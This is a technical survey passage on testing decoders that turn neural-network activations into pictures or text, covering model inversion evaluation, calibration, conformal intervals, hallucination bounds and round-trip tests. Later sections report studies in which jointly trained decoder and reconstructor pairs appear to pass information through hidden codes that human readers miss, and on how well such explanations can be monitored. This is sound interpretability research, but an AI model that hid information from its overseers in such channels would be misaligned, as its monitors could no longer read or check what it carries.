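Sometimes the scoring makes a failed reconstruction look successful. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found this in model inversion, a privacy attack on classifiers. The attacker chooses a class, such as one person in a face-recognition system, and tries to reconstruct what that person looks like. Unlike activation decoding, the attack starts from a class label and the trained classifier, and there is no single correct picture because the class covers many training photographs.

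Most recent attacks search through the faces that an image generator can produce. If G(w) is the generator's picture for the input w, the attack minimises

−log p(y | G(w)) + λL(w)

Here p(y | G(w)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the chosen person y. L(w) is a penalty that keeps the picture plausible, and λ sets its weight. The attack therefore optimises directly for pictures the classifier identifies as y, whether or not a human would recognise the person.

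The standard evaluation gives the picture to a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs for the same task, and counts the attack as successful if this classifier also labels it y. Ho and colleagues re-evaluated 27 combinations of attack, target classifier and data, one of which used dog breeds instead of faces. They showed Gemini 2.0, a model that handles images and text, each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the person and asked whether it showed the same individual.

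If Gemini's answers are treated as correct, the standard evaluation's false-positive rate is the share of reconstructions Gemini rejected that the second classifier accepted. This rate ranged from 41.33 to 99.49 percent across the 23 combinations listed in the main text.

The false-positive rate covers only the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that most of the reported successes are false. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how many of the reported successes Gemini rejected.

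| Attack and the generator's training images | Success by the standard evaluation | Success according to Gemini | False-positive rate | Reported successes that Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLGMI, celebrity photographs | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% | 26% |
| PPA, photographs from Flickr | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% | 71% |
| IFGMI, faces in museum artworks | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% | 98% |

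PLGMI has the highest false-positive rate, but Gemini classified about three-quarters of its reported successes as genuine. For IFGMI with museum artworks, Gemini classified almost none of the reported successes as genuine.

Ho and colleagues then checked whether the second classifiers accept too many faces. They assigned random identities to photographs of unrelated people and ran these through the classifiers. The classifiers confirmed the assigned identity in less than 1 percent of cases, compared with 74 to 98 percent for the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected.

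The researchers attribute the difference to adversarial features, which are patterns that make a classifier choose a class even though people see no resemblance to it. Many of the patterns that the search finds for the target classifier also work on another classifier with similar training.

Part of the difference may also come from reconstructions that have the right face shape, hair and skin tone but aren't recognisable as the person. Gemini would reject such a picture, but the second classifier could still correctly pick the person as the closest match. The picture leaks some private information, so counting it as a complete failure would understate the attack. The unrelated photographs don't test for this, because their identities were random.

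When Ho and colleagues tested Gemini on real photographs, it wrongly accepted 4.41 percent of pairs that showed different people. IFGMI's success rate of 1.56 percent is lower than that, so it may not represent any real successes. The test also doesn't show how accurate Gemini is on distorted reconstructions, although the researchers report that its answers agree well with human judgements.

Visual decoders that search for an image run a similar risk, because they adjust the picture until the target network responds as desired. A second network may then wrongly accept the picture because of the same misleading features, even if it rarely makes mistakes on ordinary photographs.

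## Calibration from one image to the next

A user can't tell from a decoder's average accuracy on held-out images which of its pictures to trust. In the two-pixel example, where h is the sum of the pixels, a perfect sampler is right 75 percent of the time overall. It is always right when h is 0 or 2, but only half the time when h is 1.

Suppose the decoder outputs a confidence with each picture. A constant 75 percent matches its overall accuracy but is too low for half the pictures and too high for the other half. If the decoder instead outputs 100 percent when h is 0 or 2 and 50 percent when h is 1, users can tell which pictures are certain and which are guesses, even though the pictures are the same as before.

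### Calibration and coverage

Calibration is agreement between the confidence a decoder states and how often it is right. For every confidence c that the decoder states,

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c

Decoded photographs are almost never exact, so researchers first have to decide what counts as correct. A photograph might count as correct if it shows a car in the right colour, or if it passes an identification test.

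A reliability diagram checks calibration on held-out images. Researchers group the readings by stated confidence, for example from 80 to 90 percent, and plot the share of correct readings in each group against the group's average confidence. A calibrated decoder's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Small groups give noisy points. With 20 readings and a true accuracy of 90 percent, the measured share has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

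A reliability diagram doesn't show whether the confidence helps anyone choose between pictures. In the two-pixel example, the decoder that always gives 75 percent has one point and the decoder that gives 50 or 100 percent has two, all exactly on the diagonal. The Brier score separates the two decoders. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right picture and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the constant 75 percent scores 0.1875 while the more informative confidence scores 0.125.

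If the reading is a number, such as the brightness of a pixel, the decoder can state an interval instead. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the interval. Like accuracy, it can hide large differences between images. If coverage is 95 percent on four-fifths of the images and 70 percent on the rest, the average is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

This decoder meets its 90 percent coverage target overall, but its intervals miss the true value for 30 percent of the harder images, three times the rate a user would expect. Measuring coverage separately for each group of images reveals the problem if someone has identified the right groups, but the hard images may share a feature that nobody recorded.

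### What stays constant across samples

Agreement between samples can also indicate confidence. Bordes and colleagues treated whatever stayed constant across samples from RCDM, their diffusion decoder, as content of the activation. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applies the same rule and adds that whatever varies is not in the representation.

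The paper introduces I-JEPA, a vision network that learns by predicting hidden parts of a photograph. One encoder processes the visible part, and a second processes the whole photograph. A predictor takes the first encoder's output and the position of a hidden block, and estimates the second encoder's activations for that block. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimated and actual activations, so I-JEPA never predicts pixels.

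To find out what the predictions contain, the researchers averaged the predictor's outputs over a block and trained an RCDM decoder to generate images from the average. Across random seeds, the samples kept large parts of objects in the correct pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car. Fine detail and background varied, so the researchers concluded that the predictor discards them.

The averaging could also explain some of that variation. In training, each hidden block covers 15 to 20 percent of the image, or roughly 40 to 50 grid positions in this network. Averaging that many activations into one can remove detail that the predictor had kept.

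The rule works only if the samples vary exactly as much as the images that could have produced the activation. When h = 1, the imperfect decoder from earlier returns (1,0) with probability 0.9 and (0,1) with probability 0.1. Five samples from it all agree 59 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a perfect sampler. When they agree, it is nearly always on (1,0), which is wrong half the time. Drawing more samples only measures the decoder's bias more precisely.

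A decoder whose samples vary too little makes invented details look certain. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, warn about this in medical and satellite imaging, where researchers often use the variation between samples as a map of uncertainty. If the samples don't follow the true distribution of images, the map can show low uncertainty for a false detail.

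Samples can also agree because of the decoder's prior, since a good decoder will draw two eyes on almost every face whatever h contains. A null-signal control, which draws samples using mismatched activations, can expose this.

A property can vary between samples even when h contains it. For example, if a decoder can't extract the colour of a car from h, the colour will vary.

Researchers can test the rule by treating the share of samples that agree as a confidence level. Of the held-out photographs for which nine out of ten samples show a red car, about 90 percent should actually show one. The I-JEPA samples are qualitative evidence and don't include such a test.

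### Conformal calibration with 99 images

Conformal calibration gives a decoder intervals with a chosen average coverage, even if its own confidence is unreliable. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024), in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard procedure. To get 90 percent coverage for the brightness of a car using 99 calibration images, researchers would proceed as follows:

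1. Finish training the decoder and fix all its settings.
2. Take 99 photographs of cars that played no part in training or tuning, run them through the target network, and decode the activations.
3. Score each picture by its error, here the absolute difference between the car's true and decoded brightness.
4. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, q.
5. For a new activation, report the decoded brightness plus or minus q.

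If q is 0.12 and the decoded brightness is 0.50, the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.62.

The procedure works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The true brightness lies inside the interval if the new score takes one of the first 90 places, which happens 90 percent of the time. For n calibration images and an allowed miss rate α, the rule is to use the score at position

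k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and α = 0.1, k is exactly 90.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new photographs. For any one calibration set of 99, the true coverage may be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A set of 999 reduces the standard deviation to about 1 point.

This version gives every picture an interval of the same width. Suppose a regression decoder returns (0.5, 0.5) when h = 1 and the exact image otherwise. Its error for the first pixel is 0.5 about half the time and zero the rest, so q is almost certain to be 0.5. The interval is then as wide when h = 0, where the decoder makes no error, as when h = 1.

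Wen and colleagues make the width vary by using samples. If z is the true value, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the values from several decoded samples, the score becomes

|z − m| / s

The interval for a new picture is then m ± qs, so it is wider when the samples vary more. If the samples generally vary too little, the scores are large, so q is large too, which widens every interval. Calibration corrects the overall scale of the intervals, but it can't identify the particular pictures whose samples are similar but wrong.

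They tested this on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the knee, which take less time if the scanner collects fewer measurements. A network reconstructs the image, and a classifier then estimates the probability of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. The interval has to contain the probability the classifier would give for the full scan. Over 10,000 random splits of 2,188 images into calibration and test sets, average coverage was very close to the 95 percent target.

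Random splits make this result almost inevitable, because the calibration and test images come from the same source. The result confirms that the method works as the mathematics predicts, but not that it would work on scans from another hospital.

The varying widths let a simulated scanner stop earlier. Wen and colleagues had it collect measurements until the interval was narrower than 0.1, this time with a coverage target of 99 percent. With fixed-width intervals, it needed half the full set of measurements for every image. With two kinds of varying-width interval, it needed on average 19 and 15 percent of the full set. Coverage stayed close to the target, although the test set contained scans of only eight knees.

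Even intervals that vary from image to image guarantee only average coverage. Wen and colleagues note that a guarantee for each input is generally impossible without further assumptions. Researchers can calibrate separately for groups they can name in advance, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, but each group then needs its own calibration images.

### An interval for every pixel

Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of calibration to whole images in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*. Their network predicts a value for each pixel, along with rough lower and upper limits. They then multiply the distance from the prediction to each limit by a number λ, which is the same for every pixel and every image.

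They choose the smallest λ for which

average miss rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α

The miss rate is the share of pixels in the n calibration images whose true values lie outside their intervals. The square root is a safety margin, and δ is the accepted risk of drawing an unlucky calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues set α and δ to 0.1. With the 3,474 calibration images in their MRI experiment, the margin is 1.8 percentage points, so the intervals could miss at most 8.2 percent of the calibration pixels. With 99 images the margin would be 10.8 points, and no λ could satisfy the condition. The researchers used tighter margins than these in their experiments.

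The method kept the miss rate within its limit on MRI, microscope images of blood cells, and electron microscope images of a fly's brain. In the fly images, the network received some pixels exactly and filled in the ones between them. Its intervals correctly shrank to zero width at the pixels it received.

Quantile regression gave the shortest intervals of the four methods tried for getting the rough limits. It trains the network to predict a chosen quantile, a value that the true pixel falls below a given share of the time. For quantile level r, true value y and prediction v, the loss is r(y − v) if the prediction is too low and (1 − r)(v − y) if it is too high. At r = 0.95, an underestimate adds 19 times as much to the loss as an equally large overestimate, so the average loss is lowest when the network predicts a value that the true pixel exceeds only 5 percent of the time.

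A single λ makes some intervals wider than necessary if some parts of an image need more correction than others. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC Quantile Uncertainty Training and Conformal Calibration for Imaging Inverse Problems*, train one network that accepts any quantile level as an input. They calibrate the quantile levels instead of the interval widths, for example by replacing 0.95 with 0.97. This change can move the limit a lot at one pixel and hardly at all at another, so the correction adapts to the image's content.

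The table compares average interval lengths for the two methods, both calibrated to 90 percent coverage and using the same type of network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and "bright pixels" are those above 0.8.

| Task | 2022 method | QUTCC | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, a quarter of the measurements | 0.1121 | 0.1116 | −0.5% |
| MRI, a sixteenth of the measurements | 0.1690 | 0.1643 | −2.8% |
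| Simulated Poisson noise, bright pixels | 0.302 | 0.187 | −38% |
| Real microscope noise, bright pixels | 0.278 | 0.286 | +3% |

Averaged over whole images, QUTCC's intervals are tighter than those of earlier conformal methods. They are not tighter in every range of brightness, although Ye and colleagues describe them as consistently tighter. The gain is small on MRI but large for Poisson noise, which is stronger in bright areas and so makes the right interval width vary a lot across the image.

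### Why pixel intervals don't certify an object

The 2022 guarantee covers the share of pixels that fall within their intervals, regardless of where those pixels are. If a kettle fills 8 percent of a picture, all of its pixels can fall outside their intervals and the picture still meets the 90 percent target, provided the other pixels fall within theirs. Angelopoulos and colleagues knew this, so they also compared miss rates between pixels with narrow and wide intervals. This comparison can show that errors fall mainly on the difficult pixels, but it doesn't test whether they are concentrated in one object.

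Intervals can also contain every true pixel value without determining what the picture shows. When h = 1 in the two-pixel example, each pixel's interval must run from 0 to 1. Together these intervals allow the images (0,0) and (1,1), neither of which gives h = 1.

Wen and colleagues make the same point about knee scans. When the samples vary a lot around the meniscus, some may show a clear tear and others a healthy knee, or all may show the tear with different noise. A map of pixel uncertainty can look the same in both cases.

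In one MRI reconstruction that Ye and colleagues show, both methods produced a feature that wasn't in the true scan and gave that area wide intervals. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how often wide intervals mark false features. Wide intervals are also common along the edges of real objects.

The alternative is to calibrate the answer to a specific question, as Wen and colleagues do with the torn meniscus. To check for kettles in decoded kitchens, researchers could run a kettle detector on each calibration photograph and on the picture decoded from it, and use the difference between the two outputs as the score. If the detector gives a new decoded picture 0.9 and q is 0.6, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1, which is too wide to tell whether there was a kettle.

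This interval covers what the detector would output for the original photograph, and that output may be wrong. If only the kettle matters, a probe could predict the detector's output directly from h, without decoding an image.

### When new activations differ from the calibration set

The argument about ranks holds only if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. Suppose the 90th smallest error on everyday photographs is 0.12, but half of all street maps have larger errors. The same intervals would then cover the truth for only half the maps, and the calibration results would not show this. QUTCC has the same weakness, and Ye and colleagues caution that it may show low uncertainty for rare events or unfamiliar data.

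The guarantee can fail for a selected group of readings even when the source stays the same. Out of 1,000 intervals with 90 percent coverage, about 100 miss the true value. If a researcher picks the 20 strangest readings to study, all 20 could be among those 100.

Wen, Angelopoulos, Ye and their colleagues developed these methods for imaging, where researchers know how the instrument turns an object into measurements. None of them tested a decoder of network activations. The basic procedure should transfer easily to vision encoders, because anyone with the network can run 99 new photographs through it. But the guarantee would apply only to activations from similar photographs, not to activations that researchers have edited or that a model computes from text. With text there is no true image to compare with, so researchers can't compute the scores and have to rely on weaker evidence, such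 as agreement across seeds and judges.

### Images that no decoder can tell apart

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visibly implausible artefacts from plausible details that the measurement doesn't support. People can often recognise an artefact from the picture alone, without any calibration, but they usually need the original to check a plausible detail. The paper's method reduces such errors by making the diffusion model's own updates more cautious. When people could also see the original face, they preferred the new method's pictures in 91.1 percent of the cases that weren't ties. A more cautious decoder still can't recover information that the measurement lacks.

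Iagaru and colleagues calculate how much error this missing information makes unavoidable. In their setting, a decoder receives a measurement y = f(x) + e, where the noise e is smaller than some limit ε. The feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced y. If x and x′ are both in this set, the decoder can't know which of them produced y. For any picture g it returns,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − g‖ + ‖g − x′‖

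so g must differ from at least one of them by half the distance between them or more. No better architecture or training can remove this error.

When h = 1 in the two-pixel network, the feasible set contains (1,0) and (0,1), which are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Any decoder's worst-case error is therefore at least half that distance, or about 0.71. A decoder that returns the unrealistic grey picture (0.5, 0.5) achieves this minimum, while one that always returns (1,0) has a worst-case error of 1.41.

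Iagaru and colleagues call a decoder consistent if putting its picture back through f reproduces y to within the noise. They prove two results about such decoders:

- An invented detail can change the noise-free measurement by at most 2ε. The original image and the decoded one both have to match y to within ε, so they can't be further apart than that.
- If a consistent decoder returns only realistic images, and its samples for y differ by less than half the width of the feasible set, there is some image in the set on which it invents a detail.

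The decoder that always returns (1,0) is wrong when the image is (0,1). So agreement between samples is no reassurance when very different images could have produced the same measurement. A decoder whose samples agree must then be wrong about at least one of those images, though not necessarily the one it was given.

The researchers illustrated this with brain scans by taking a cyst from one scan, removing the part that would affect the measurements, and pasting the rest into another scan. The result still looked realistic. The network's reconstructions with and without the cyst were almost the same, and neither showed it, so the network would leave out this cyst if a patient had it. When they tried a larger mass, much of it did affect the measurements, so a consistent decoder couldn't have invented that mass. The limit depends on the particular detail, so some details in a picture may be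 trustworthy while others aren't.

Another experiment used networks trained to enlarge small images of handwritten digits. Without noise, the network produced no false details in the first 100 test images, because no two digits in the dataset shrink to the same small image. With noise, several digits could have produced the same input, and the network produced more false details as the noise increased.

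A vision encoder resembles the noise-free case because it adds no noise apart from rounding. Two different photographs rarely produce exactly the same activation, so the feasible set for h usually contains only one photograph and, strictly, the unavoidable error is zero. But a real decoder may be unable to use very small differences in h, so researchers would have to measure the smallest difference it can use and treat that as the noise. If removing a kettle from a photograph changes h by less than this, any kettle the decoder draws there is a guess.

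## Feeding the picture back through the network

Researchers can test a decoded picture without the original photograph by putting the picture back through the target network. In this round-trip test, they decode the activation h into a picture g(h), run the picture through the network, and measure how far the new activation is from h:

round-trip error = ‖f(g(h)) − h‖²

Iagaru and colleagues call a decoder "consistent" if it keeps this round-trip error within the noise. Accuracy scores and conformal calibration both need true images for comparison, but anyone who has h and the network can compute the round-trip error for a single reading. This works even if the photograph is private or lost, or if someone has edited h so that no photograph produced it.

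If h came unchanged from a photograph x, then f(x) = h, so x has an error of zero. A picture with a larger error therefore can't be an exact copy of x, though other pictures can also have an error of zero.

### Wrong pictures that pass

In the two-pixel example, the network outputs the sum of the pixels. Suppose the photograph is (1,0), so h = 1.

| Decoded picture | Its activation | Round-trip error | Squared pixel error |
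|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The picture (0,1) passes perfectly even though both its pixels are wrong, while (1,1) fails with only one wrong pixel. The test shows only that the pixels must add up to 1, which was already clear from h, so it can't distinguish between pictures that do.

The same happens with anything a network discards. The digit classifier that Nash and colleagues studied keeps almost no information about position, so a picture with the right digit in the wrong place should pass this test almost perfectly. Details added by the decoder's prior also pass if the network ignores them.

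### How small an error is small enough

Large encoders rarely give two photographs exactly the same activation, so a decoded picture almost always has some round-trip error. Researchers need a baseline to judge how large that error is.

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, used real photographs for this comparison. Their decoder steers Stable Diffusion towards a small round-trip error, without any further training. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished picture x̂, runs x̂ through the target network, and changes the predicted noise ε to

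ε′ = ε + w∇‖f(x̂) − h‖²

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the partly denoised image, rescaled to keep it stable, and w sets the strength of the steering. The decoder repeats each of the first five steps 1,000 times, because these steps largely determine the layout. It then returns whichever picture had the smallest error along the way. One picture takes about two and a half hours.

The researchers decoded activations from 200 photographs and compared the errors with those of the nearest real photograph, the other photograph in the collection whose activation was closest to h. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, they also tested RCDM, the diffusion decoder that Bordes and colleagues introduced.

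| Target network and photographs | Guided decoder | RCDM | Nearest real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 0.057 | not tested | 1.297 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.092 | not tested | 1.239 |
| ResNet-50, both collections | 8.6 | 277.2 | 70.7 |

The CLIP errors for the guided decoder come from a repeat run, which gave similar results to the first. In the first run, every decoded picture was closer to h than any other photograph in the collection. Yet when three graduate students compared the pictures with the originals, 6.3 percent of their ratings for COCO and 13.6 percent for ImageNet were "unrecognisable". The most common rating was "recognisable, but with major unrealism". One picture had a very small error, but the raters couldn't make out the grey fox in the original photograph.

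Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP represents the appearance of grey foxes poorly. The steering may instead have found adversarial features, like those in model inversion attacks. Because the decoder searches for a picture with a small round-trip error, a small error is weak evidence that the picture is right.

The test is more informative about RCDM, which receives h but never checks the activation of the picture it draws. Its pictures looked plausible, but their average error was about four times that of the nearest real photograph. The larger error did go with less accurate pictures. They lost details that the guided decoder kept, such as the red parts of a tarantula's legs, and the raters gave them lower scores.

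The result can also depend on how researchers measure distance. CLIP converts captions as well as images into activations, so Shirahama and colleagues tried decoding 100 captions. The cosine similarity between the caption's activation and the decoded picture's was 0.60 on average, compared with 0.25 for the photograph that the caption described. By this measure, the decoded pictures matched the captions better than the real photographs did, although they looked completely different from the photographs. But the squared distance was large, averaging 66, partly because the caption activations were about five times as long as those of photographs, a difference that cosine similarity ignores. The researchers concluded that no real images have activations near those of the captions.

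### Right pictures that fail

A correct picture can have a large round-trip error if something has disturbed the activation it was decoded from. Onoo and colleagues recovered photographs from activations to which they had added a lot of noise. Running one of these recovered photographs through the network should give roughly the original activation, which is far from the noisy one.

Suppose a network outputs the sum of two pixels twice, so the picture (1, 0) gives the activation (1, 1). If noise changes this to (1.3, 0.7), the best match is still a picture whose pixels add up to 1. Its round-trip error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, all of it due to the noise. No picture has a smaller error, because the network's two outputs are always equal.

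Onoo and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to this kind of redundancy. They define an image's "representation size" as the largest disturbance from which their search still recovers the image almost exactly. In VGG19, this size was zero for random noise images at every layer they tested. It was larger for eight correctly classified photographs than for eight misclassified ones, especially in later layers.

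These differences suggest that no single cut-off for the round-trip error will suit every layer and image. To choose a cut-off for the layer they want to study, researchers could decode held-out photographs at that layer and check whether pictures with smaller round-trip errors are more accurate. For edited or estimated activations, they would also need to allow for error that no picture could remove.

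### A picture that carries a hidden code

A language model that accepts only text can't process a decoded picture, so researchers have to train another network, called a reconstructor, to turn the picture back into an activation. If they train the decoder and reconstructor together, the two networks can learn to encode the activation in ways unrelated to what the picture appears to show. The decoder might, for example, store it in slight variations of colour. The reconstructor could then recover the activation, but a person looking at the picture would learn nothing about it.

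*Pixel Auto-Encoder* tests such a pair on LFM3-1.7B, a 24-layer language model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each position in the text, the decoder turns the 2,048 numbers of the layer-14 activation into a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in 32 colours. The reconstructor turns the picture back into 2,048 numbers, which the later layers take as input.

Each picture can hold 1,024 × 5 = 5,120 bits. The pictures are supposed to resemble symbols from a fixed set of 1,613, and specifying one symbol takes fewer than 11 bits. That leaves a lot of room for information that a viewer wouldn't notice.

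The researchers trained the system in three stages:

1. They trained the decoder and reconstructor only to reproduce activations. People can't read the pictures from this stage.
2. They added a penalty for differing from a target symbol. To choose the targets, they averaged the model's activations just before it reached the word for each symbol, then gave each position the symbol with the most similar average. The penalty was stronger for closer matches and zero for about half the positions.
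3. They fine-tuned the later layers to work with the reconstructed activations.

Damage to the language model was measured by the KL divergence between its next-token predictions and the original model's, which is zero if the predictions are identical. After the second stage, the divergence was 0.392, compared with 0.118 for a version trained for just as long without the symbol penalty. Fine-tuning reduced the 0.392 to 0.310.

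Making the pictures readable therefore made them preserve the activation less well, especially where the penalty was strongest. The pictures that preserved it best were mostly unreadable. Before fine-tuning, the tenth of positions with the strongest penalty had an average similarity to their symbols of 0.614 and a divergence of 0.971. Where the penalty was zero, the similarity was only 0.056 and the divergence 0.242.

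The researchers then took the 10% of positions where the pictures most resembled their symbols and changed some pixels in those pictures to random colours. The last column shows perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Pixels changed | Similarity to symbol | Divergence from original model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 0.653 | 41.2 |
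| 1% (about 10 pixels) | 0.880 | 1.385 | 84.1 |
| 5% (about 51 pixels) | 0.813 | 3.591 | 727 |

Changing 1 percent of the pixels leaves the symbol easy to recognise but more than doubles the divergence. The model's predictions therefore depend on details that a viewer would probably ignore.

A hidden code would produce this result, but the result doesn't prove that there is one. The reconstructor trained only on pictures without random specks, so the specks could have disrupted it even if the original pixels held no hidden information. The researchers say the mechanism is unclear. One test would be to replace each picture with a clean copy of its symbol. If the predictions got much worse, the small departures from the symbol must have carried useful information. Training the reconstructor on speckled pictures would show whether it can learn to ignore the specks.

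The visible symbol has some influence on the model's prediction. Given the text "My favorite animal is the", the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When the researchers replaced the picture at "the" with the symbol for a bird, the most likely word became "bird", and with the symbol for milk it became "milk". They tried 18 symbols at each of four positions, for 72 replacements in all. The new symbol's word ranked in the top ten in 37 cases and first in 14 of those. Before the replacements, the median rank of the 18 words was between 754 and 1,332, depending on the position.

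These results are hard to explain if the symbols are only decoration. However, the reconstructor had learned to associate each symbol's exact pixels with certain activations, so it may not recognise a bird the way a person does. Redrawing the bird in another style would test this. The word also stayed outside the top ten in almost half the trials.

All the results come from one training run with a single random seed, so another run might depend either less or more on fine pixel details. The fixed set of symbols is also a limit, because every position gets one of the 1,613 symbols as its target, even if none fits the activation well.

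### The same test with text

Natural language autoencoders use text instead of a picture. One network, the verbaliser, writes a short explanation of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into an activation. Anthropic introduced the method in 2026, and researchers have since studied its round-trip test more closely than the one that uses pictures.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful round trip shows only that the text picks out the right activation. Suppose an explanation mentions words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If "sorry" is enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim about softening bad news can be false without affecting the score.

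Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related problem on one released system. Each activation's own explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then compared it with fluent versions that had one, two or four claims altered, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave the closer reconstruction only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. With one altered claim the figure was 60 percent, and the 95 percent interval, from 47 to 73 percent, includes chance.

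Altering a claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless changes in wording than to a changed fact.

Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, which is doubtful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked explanations from a released system for the same language model against the source text. A judge model rated 93 percent of the explanations' claims as contradicted or unsupported by the text. If a claim was already false before Denamganaï altered it, neither version should have scored higher, and such claims would pull the result towards 50 percent.

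Lek and colleagues also retrained the method on three open models. As reconstruction improved, a judge got better at answering questions about the source from the explanation alone, but unsupported claims and writing defects also became more common. An index combining these two problems correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. All of these measures changed as training went on, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes more false claims. Still, a rising round-trip score is no sign that false claims are becoming rarer.

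*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) also provides direct evidence of private codes. Dingeto trained verbalisers and reconstructors together on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts he knew. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When he swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect. This suggests that the code was private to the original pair.

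Codes may not be the main problem in released systems. Denamganaï had another language model reword the explanations, and the median rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as switching to another activation's explanation. This is evidence against a private vocabulary, although the rewording model was closely related to the verbaliser. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in a released system's explanations and found that only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims clearly affected the reconstruction. His test misses many real effects, so the true share is probably higher. The reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general topic of the text.

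### Proposed remedies and what carries over to pictures

Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, instead of a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly narrows this to left or right. These two directions average to zero, as all four do, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the explanation would earn no reward. Flow-NLA can reward this information. The change resembles moving from a regression decoder to a sampler.

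| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Judge picks the true continuation from ten, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims with almost no loss of useful information, but most of its claims still lacked support. Its reward also depends on predicting the activation and includes no direct check of the claims.

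Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the target network so that simple probes can extract chosen facts from its activations. On the artificial data, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes could extract the chosen content reliably, but a new verbaliser stated it correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with almost never without RECAP. RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance. It also alters the target network, so it can't be used to find out how the network represented those facts before.

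Denamganaï suggests training with a reward for explanations that outperform false alternatives, but hasn't tested this. Šekrst and Geld propose checking individual claims by intervention, but haven't run experiments either.

None of these researchers tested a visual decoder, but the idea of rivals is easy to apply to pictures. If a decoded kitchen contains a kettle, researchers can erase the kettle, fill the gap naturally, and run both versions through the target network. A clearly larger round-trip error without the kettle is some evidence that h contains information about it. If the error barely changes, the test provides no such evidence, however small the error is. In the two-pixel example, (1,0) has a lower error than the rival (1,1) but the same error as (0,1), so the test supports the claim that one pixel is on but not a claim about which one.

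Private codes are a greater concern when researchers train the decoder and reconstructor together than when they use a vision encoder with fixed weights, which can't adapt to the decoder. To repeat Dingeto's swap with a trained reconstructor, researchers can train another one separately, on pictures from a different decoder. They can also have someone redraw the picture, keeping everything a viewer would notice, and give the copy to the original reconstructor. If the reconstructor recovers the activation from the original picture but not from the copy, the round trip probably depends on details that a viewer would miss.

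## Reading pictures from text, where no true image exists

When a model computes an activation from a word, researchers have no true image to compare the decoded picture with, so they can't use any test that requires one. They can only compare the picture with the text, which is a weaker test. For example, if a question describes an elephant without naming it, they can check whether the picture shows an elephant. But the activation at the word they chose may not yet represent an elephant, so a picture of something else could still be accurate. The pixel art that *Pixel Auto-Encoder* produces from a language model has the same problem.

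### Diffusion Lens

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, studied image generators that work from a written prompt. In these generators, a text encoder turns the prompt into activations, and a diffusion model draws a picture from the activations of the encoder's last layer. The researchers instead took activations from an earlier layer, passed them through the encoder's final normalisation step, and gave them to the diffusion model. This needed no training. Without the normalisation step, the pictures were meaningless.

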